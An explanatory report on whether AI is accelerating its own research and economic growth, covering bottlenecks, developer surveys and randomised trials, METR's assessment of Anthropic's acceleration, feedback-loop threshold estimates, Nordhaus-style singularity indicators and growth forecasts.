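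Conversable Economist gives land as an example of something AI cannot make more of. If land earned 5% of all income and everything else became unlimited, output would rise 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else were 0.5, and less than fourfold if it were 0.3. Better technology can get more out of the same land, for example through higher crop yields and taller buildings. Chips and software need very little land, so it would probably limit the economy as a whole long before it limited AI research.

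### Time, law and consent

Some processes take time because of what they measure. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, even if an AI designed the drug in an afternoon. An industry study of drugs in development from 2011 to 2020 found that those that succeeded took an average of 10.5 years from their first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of those entering trials did succeed. AI could help a lot by choosing better candidates, and companies can run many trials side by side. Neither makes a single trial much shorter, although researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as lower blood pressure, in place of the final result. (Conversable Economist suggests that longer and healthier lives may matter more than any effect of AI on economic growth, and they would barely appear in output statistics.)

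Many people would also rather deal with a person than a machine. Jones points out that a phone can beat the world's best chess player, yet chess has never been more popular, and that football fans want to watch Lionel Messi, not a robot. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* examines whether such tastes could preserve workers' share of income, which falls towards zero in the standard models once machines can do nearly everything.

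A preference for services provided by people could slow growth in measured output, because a growing share of spending would go to services that do not become more productive. It would do much less to slow technology, because people do not insist that a human design their computer chips. A society could keep its human teachers, nurses and footballers while machines took over research and rapidly advanced it.

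The law can keep people in jobs that machines are able to do. US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, although software already handles most of a typical flight. Such rules can last for decades when they protect safety or an organised profession. But they are easier to change than the length of a drug trial, and a country that kept them might fall behind one that did not. The Forethought interview argues that this competition makes it hard for any country to hold back growth for long. The argument is stronger for chips and weapons than for classrooms, since a country loses little to its rivals by keeping human teachers.

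Opposition to data centres affects the AI industry more directly. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. People object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills, and both Republicans and Democrats have supported the campaigns.

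Most of these projects were delayed rather than cancelled, and a company that one county turns away can try another county or country. But each move takes months, and a feedback loop that needs more chips in every round cannot run faster than people allow those chips to be plugged in.

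## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI capabilities rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. Outside evaluators think AI's own work accounts for most of the current speed-up. But the best public calculation suggests this feedback is still too weak to sustain itself without more chips and people.

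### Opinions and self-reports

Researchers' opinions are the weakest evidence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become very good at coding, then to do parts of AI research, and finally to do all of it.

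The participants disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The company researchers may have seen stronger models, but they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, which is too few to separate these explanations.

Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve more of the best coding and research systems for their own use, partly because chips are scarce. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A laboratory would then gain more by using its AI than by selling it. Others replied that companies need customers to keep investors interested. If the majority is right, the strongest feedback could occur inside laboratories while the public uses weaker models.

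Surveys of people who use AI at work are a little more informative. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. When asked about speed, the median worker reported a threefold speedup. Speed can rise more than value because AI encourages people to do less important tasks. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, even if the project hardly needs one.

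Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Such answers should be discounted for several reasons. In METR's survey, seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know its research on this kind of error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because its sample was small and its questions too coarse.

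Surveys may be better at showing a trend. METR asked workers the same question about three dates. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. But they gave all three answers in the same survey, so the results do not show whether their estimates changed over time.

### Code, experiments and decisions

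Counts of code don't rely on people's memory. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Longer code is not necessarily better, and some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but without AI the company would probably have left much of it undone. Human review of the new code has also become a bottleneck.

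METR (2026) used records of people working with AI to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with a coding agent in January 2026. METR treats this as a soft upper bound because the analysis covers only tasks that people chose to do with AI.

Tests with a fixed goal show more clearly what AI can do. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These results show that AI has become much better at improving code when someone else sets the goal and a computer can measure the result. They do not mean that Anthropic can train its main models 52 times as fast, because the 52-fold figure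 depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

In a broader test, Claude agents studied a safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

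Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better 64% of the time.

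This does not mean that Claude makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly one time in ten (an invented figure), a model with these success rates would beat them on about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models are improving than that they make better decisions than people.

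How a company uses its computing is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thinks the coding help is valuable. But the figure doesn't show how much the AI helps. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 1% to 100%.

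### What the randomised trials found

Randomised trials are the best way to tell whether AI caused a change in speed, and METR (2026) describes two. In both, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. Developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, which is the main reason to distrust the surveys.

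The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks these figures probably understate AI's benefits, because the study often missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from joining.

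The trials are therefore strong evidence that AI tools did little to help these developers in early 2025, but only weak evidence of how large the gains have been since. They also cover ordinary software projects, where people spend their time differently from researchers who train AI models.

### One company's acceleration

The strongest evidence of faster AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it measures how fast the models improved. METR, which took no payment for the work, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

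METR's main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

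METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the change is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

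Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The estimate also covers "well specified tasks" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it may not apply to work without a clear right answer.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),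 METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The acceleration could instead have come from training models to reason at length before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024. OpenAI had begun this training by then, and its coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump that year, so their jump in late 2025 could be the same gain arriving later.

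The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. So progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing much of the research.

METR attributes the current pace mainly to AI but accepts that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons for that judgement are redacted. A late gain from reasoning should mean Anthropic improves at a new steady rate, while feedback from AI research could make the rate keep rising. Twelve months of scores are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

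### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, and Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
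2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments grows no faster than before, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the gain needed by now may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold with internal models, close to Cotra's tenfold result. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because staff tend to overestimate and Cotra's figure depends on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the gain at that step would be only about three- to fivefold.

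For the same reason, large gains for individuals can have small effects on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only part of what produces better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

Algorithms may account for more of the recent growth in AI capabilities than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated this growth (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations for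 training, and many used considerably fewer. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

If Kaplan is right, faster research has more effect on overall progress. To double the overall rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.25 times as fast if they provide 80% of progress, compared with three times as fast if they provide half. But the record does not show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. Some of these algorithms may also work only with large amounts of computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem is probably small, because companies are likely to remeasure their algorithms every few months.

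The published data include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the data. Measurements of AI's contribution that rely on public models are therefore out of date. Even for public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

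### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A speed-up can be large and still fade. To find out whether this one could sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch's index, so making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.

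The middle quantity is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the three quantities to multiply to about 1. The answer is about 0.15 (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1), which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then add 0.065 points, which would add about 1% to research effort and so improve algorithms by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

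Past gains look smaller than that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown any clear benefit from AI for engineers. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's poll implies, their productivity rose about 9% per point. The total is then about 0.56, so each round of feedback is a little over half the size of the one before.

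Several of the inputs could be wrong by enough to matter. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumptions | Gain per point | Gain needed per point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Twelvefold gain over 30 points | 9% | 15% | 0.54 |
| Fourfold gain over 16 points, and algorithms improve tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

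The second row may be more realistic than the first, because staff probably overestimate their gains, and even a true fourfold gain in labour would only double research effort if experiments mattered as much as labour.

The third row accounts for newer models. Staff now report a twelvefold gain, but that would reach 15% a point only if Anthropic's internal models scored no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it, and the company has since built much stronger models. The 30 points in the table are a guess, but newer models may hardly change the average because the score has risen along with the reported gain.

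The latest gains could still be above the average. Reported productivity tripled between March and November 2026, from fourfold to twelvefold. If Anthropic's best models gained eight points in that time, each point was worth about 15%, which is the threshold. At the pace METR measured, they probably gained more, so each point would be worth less than that. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of a point to rise as models improve, so a total below 1 in 2026 does not rule out a higher one soon.

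The last row uses another published estimate, that algorithms across all stages of AI development improve tenfold a year. This would double the return to research and halve the gain needed, so the feedback would already be strong enough to reach the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running so many coding agents, which would lower the return again. The feedback therefore seems fairly close to the threshold, but this calculation cannot establish whether it is above or below.

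In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a similar threshold using a different model, which compares how much each gain helps later research with how quickly research gets harder. In this model, fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining feedback. A company could double its progress by hiring and buying chips while its feedback stayed weak, and another could pass the threshold but at first accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

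Burtsev also finds that several laboratories together can pass a threshold that none passes alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two laboratories gets 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Each laboratory's total is then 1.1, so progress accelerates. The spread of research methods between AI companies could therefore matter even if AI spread slowly through the rest of the economy.

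### Mathematics and other work that is easy to check

Even self-sustaining progress in algorithms might not speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Self-sustaining progress requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become superhuman at making training code faster while remaining unreliable at running a building site or managing a difficult negotiation.

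Narrow progress could also stop early and so speed up AI development only temporarily. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it is. Further progress would then depend on other parts of AI development, such as inventing new model designs, where a fair test may take months and many chips.

Cunningham and colleagues predicted in September 2026 that AI might solve old problems in mathematics while making slow progress in messier fields. Mathematics suits AI because people or computers can check a proof. Three weeks later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena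 Project, "...and the proof is checked in Lean", November 2026). In November, AI also helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

These results show that AI can discover things that experts have not. They are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is excellent when mathematicians can discard the failures, but it would be useless for medical diagnoses if doctors could find the correct 9% only by treating every patient.

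AI research is somewhere between the two. A computer can test a program's speed within minutes, and Claude's 52-fold speed-up came from that kind of work. Choosing which large model to train next is much harder to check, because a company may not learn that it chose badly until after months of computing. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

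Some signs suggest that broader abilities are improving too. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results. These tasks had no clear specification, and engineers often did not know beforehand what would count as a good answer. Narrow progress could also improve broader abilities if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples.

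The economy would need that kind of progress in many more fields, and people would have to use it. Epoch AI's survey found that few American workers outside software yet leave whole office tasks to AI. Low use can reflect slow adoption as well as limited ability, so it does not show that AI's broad capabilities have stopped improving. It does mean that AI development could double in speed with little immediate effect on economic output.

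## Do economic statistics show an acceleration?

Economic statistics do not yet show an acceleration. In the United States, AI has clearly raised investment and share prices, but output and productivity are growing at about their usual pace. A runaway acceleration of the whole economy is therefore very unlikely to have begun. The statistics are much weaker evidence about whether one could begin, because the faster progress has so far been in AI development itself.

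### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus examined whether the economy was approaching a singularity in a study first released in 2015 and published in final form in 2021. Its main model has two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Information capital gets better and cheaper every year. If firms can easily substitute it for labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), they spend a growing share of their money on it until production needs hardly any labour. The growth rate then keeps rising, because output pays for more and better information capital.

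In one simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital owners' share of income reaches 80%.

The table gives the six tests that follow from this model, with results from an early draft that used US data to about 2014.

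| Test | Why it matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1? | If not, better computers eventually stop raising growth | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | The model predicts ever faster growth | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Firms would be replacing workers with machines | Yes, by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
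| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Cheap information capital would pile up | No, the ratio had been falling slowly |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Firms would buy more of whatever improves fastest | Yes, but it would take over a century to dominate |
| Are official figures missing large productivity gains? | Growth could be speeding up unseen | No sign of it outside information technology |

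If capital's share of income kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The rise may have little to do with computers, because some of it probably came from housing or measurement errors. Nordhaus tentatively concluded in 2021 that the singularity "is not near".

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of these tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The Lab dropped two others because nobody produces timely, reliable figures for them. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which could rise at first if machines accumulated before they raised output much, then fall as each machine produced more. A falling ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus thought.

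The Lab added several indicators, including interest rates and energy use. Its ratings of 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
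| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity and in energy use; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

No indicator counted against a transformation, but the Lab saw "no decisive evidence" of one.

Both strong ratings may reflect only old trends. For each indicator, the Lab fits a straight line to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the indicator would have fluctuated if the trend had stopped in 2010. A recent value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one higher than 80% as mild evidence.

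Suppose a share stood at 30% in 2010 and had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach about 35% in 2026. The Lab would compare this with simulations centred on 30% and might well rate it as strong evidence, even though the rise had not sped up. The Lab chose this method because it treats a persistent trend as evidence. In its notes, the Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trend.

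Six of the twelve indicators scored mild or strong. About two or three would have done so by chance even if every trend had stopped in 2010, so something has probably changed since then, although several of the indicators overlap. But the three that directly measure growth in output and productivity are all neutral.

The supply-chain measure comes closest to measuring the loop in which machines build more machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, added up across all suppliers. If that share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without any paid human work. The share is flat or falling slightly.

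### Has AI raised productivity?

Output per hour in US business outside farming grew by roughly 2% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the rate of about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but slower than during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

Economists disagree about how much of the improvement came from AI. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's gains had become visible. Officials had just lowered their estimate of jobs added in 2025 by about 400,000, which implied that fewer people had produced the same output. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. His figure relied partly on a forecast of 3.7% annualized economic growth in the fourth quarter. The first official estimate,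 published days later, was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas also came to think in March 2026, after a large upward revision, that national data were showing gains from AI. Imas had previously thought the gains found in studies of particular jobs were not yet visible in the national data.

Economists at the Federal Reserve disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI, though they still expect AI to have large and lasting effects. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

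The two sides may read the same figures differently because a gain from AI could be real but too small to detect reliably in a year or two of data. The share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI rose by about 2.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. As a rough estimate, if they got 25% more done in those hours (an assumed figure), the increase in use would have raised total output per hour by about 0.55%, or around 0.3 percentage points a year. That would matter over a decade, but quarterly productivity growth often swings by several points, which would obscure so small a gain in the short run.

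The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so government economists also have to infer its effects. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds in its main calculation that AI raises productivity. The results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year. They may miss some gains, for example when staff finish their work early without telling them. But if the economy were close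 to runaway growth, many executives should already have noticed gains in productivity.

### What data centres add to GDP

AI stands out most in investment. Furman puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. But the extra building had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Furman's simulations using the Federal Reserve's main economic model.

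This is because America imports most of the equipment. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. The stock market boom has made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%. The building boom began in mid-2024, so this adds less than 0.3 percentage points to growth a year.

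The simulations cover only the demand that AI creates, not what people produce by using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for its chips. A feedback loop depends on whether those chips later help to produce more output or better AI.

AI has also taken resources from elsewhere. Private investment outside computing, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman explains that in an economy near full employment, extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housebuilding. Carollo and colleagues add that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre supplies have jumped enough to affect overall inflation. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but for now each dollar of AI revenue buys less computing power.

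*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the US canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. But it is far below the share that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated would be needed for AI workers alone to produce explosive growth, which is a fifth of output.

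### What investors seem to expect

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses technology companies' capital spending to estimate how much growth the companies expect, since they would not spend so much unless they expected a large return. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion. If the companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, spending on this scale makes sense only if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive.

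That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If further jumps of the same size followed, the total could reach 58 points. Over four years, that would average about 12% growth a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but well below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

The calculation measures what companies believe, and they could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre in the late 1990s. Companies may also be spending partly to keep up with rivals. In that case the last dollar they spend may not break even, and the implied gain in productivity is too high.

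Interest rates provide a broader measure of expectations. People who are sure they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest textbook model, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises real (after-inflation) interest rates by about one point. If investors were confident of 30% growth, rates would be far higher than any in modern American history. The Stanford lab describes the rate on ten-year government bonds as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution".

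Investors could think a boom is a real possibility without pushing interest rates up much, because uncertainty makes safe bonds more attractive and holds their rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth is expected to average about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises by three points. Today's interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but investors may still think it possible. A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, because heavy borrowing to build data centres can push rates up too.

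### How much does a quiet record prove?

Some of AI's benefits may never appear in economic statistics. Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don't* that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in them. If someone asks a free chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, they are better off, but measured output falls by $300.

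This is a good reason to distrust GDP as a measure of how much people gain from AI, but a weaker reason to think that runaway growth could stay hidden. As Nordhaus points out, an uncounted improvement in something businesses use should still appear as higher productivity in those businesses. A chatbot that helps an insurer settle more claims raises the insurer's measured output, whatever the chatbot costs. And if a loop kept building more chips, robots and power stations, statisticians already count those things.

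Delay is a better explanation for the lack of visible gains. Computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and gains can go unmeasured while firms reorganise, a pattern known as the J-curve. However, a weak technology would also show just as little effect after four years.

Growth that is heading toward a singularity can also look ordinary for a long time. In the simple feedback equation, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach infinite output in 50 years if the elasticity is 2. After ten years its growth rate would be only 2.5%, and a couple of recessions could hide the increase. After 25 years it would be 4%, which would be hard to miss, with 25 years still left. But if the elasticity is 6, an economy growing at 2% has only ten years left. These cases can't be told apart by the growth rate alone, and AI could raise the elasticity itself by taking over more research.

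In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Nordhaus's results, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted that slow trends count against an early singularity. Periods of slow growth tend to persist, and the commenter thought the current one implied a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. But the commenter also noted that Nordhaus relied on a fairly short run of data and strong assumptions about technological change. The slow-growth argument is reasonable if the future resembles the past, but the case for a singularity rests on AI breaking that pattern by doing research without people.

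If AI did transform the economy within a few years, the change would probably be obvious. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, dropping nearly four percentage points a year, around eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found. The 2026 figures show nothing similar.

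Economic statistics would give little warning of an intelligence explosion that began inside a laboratory. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast is 13 months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Statisticians publish productivity figures quarterly and revise them for years, so on that timetable superintelligence could arrive before anyone knew how fast the economy had been growing at the start.

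## What do forecasters expect, and how good have their forecasts been?

Most economists expect AI to add between almost nothing and three percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, but a few models produce growth of 18% or even 30% a year. In the past two years, most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. That record is weak evidence about growth, which has so far stayed about where most of them expected.

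### From 0.07 points to 30%

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve of them predict that AI will add less than three percentage points a year to growth. The table shows six of the 14, including those from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; and the bank Goldman Sachs. Some are for productivity and others for output.

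| Forecast | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points extra a year | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points extra | AI affects 10% of output at first, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points extra | Fairly wide adoption, in countries with large finance and technology sectors |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points extra | Wide adoption of AI that could do up to a quarter of current work |
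| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | about 18% in total | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| *GATE*, 2025 | 30% in total | Enormous investment, and AI that can do most tasks within 20 years |

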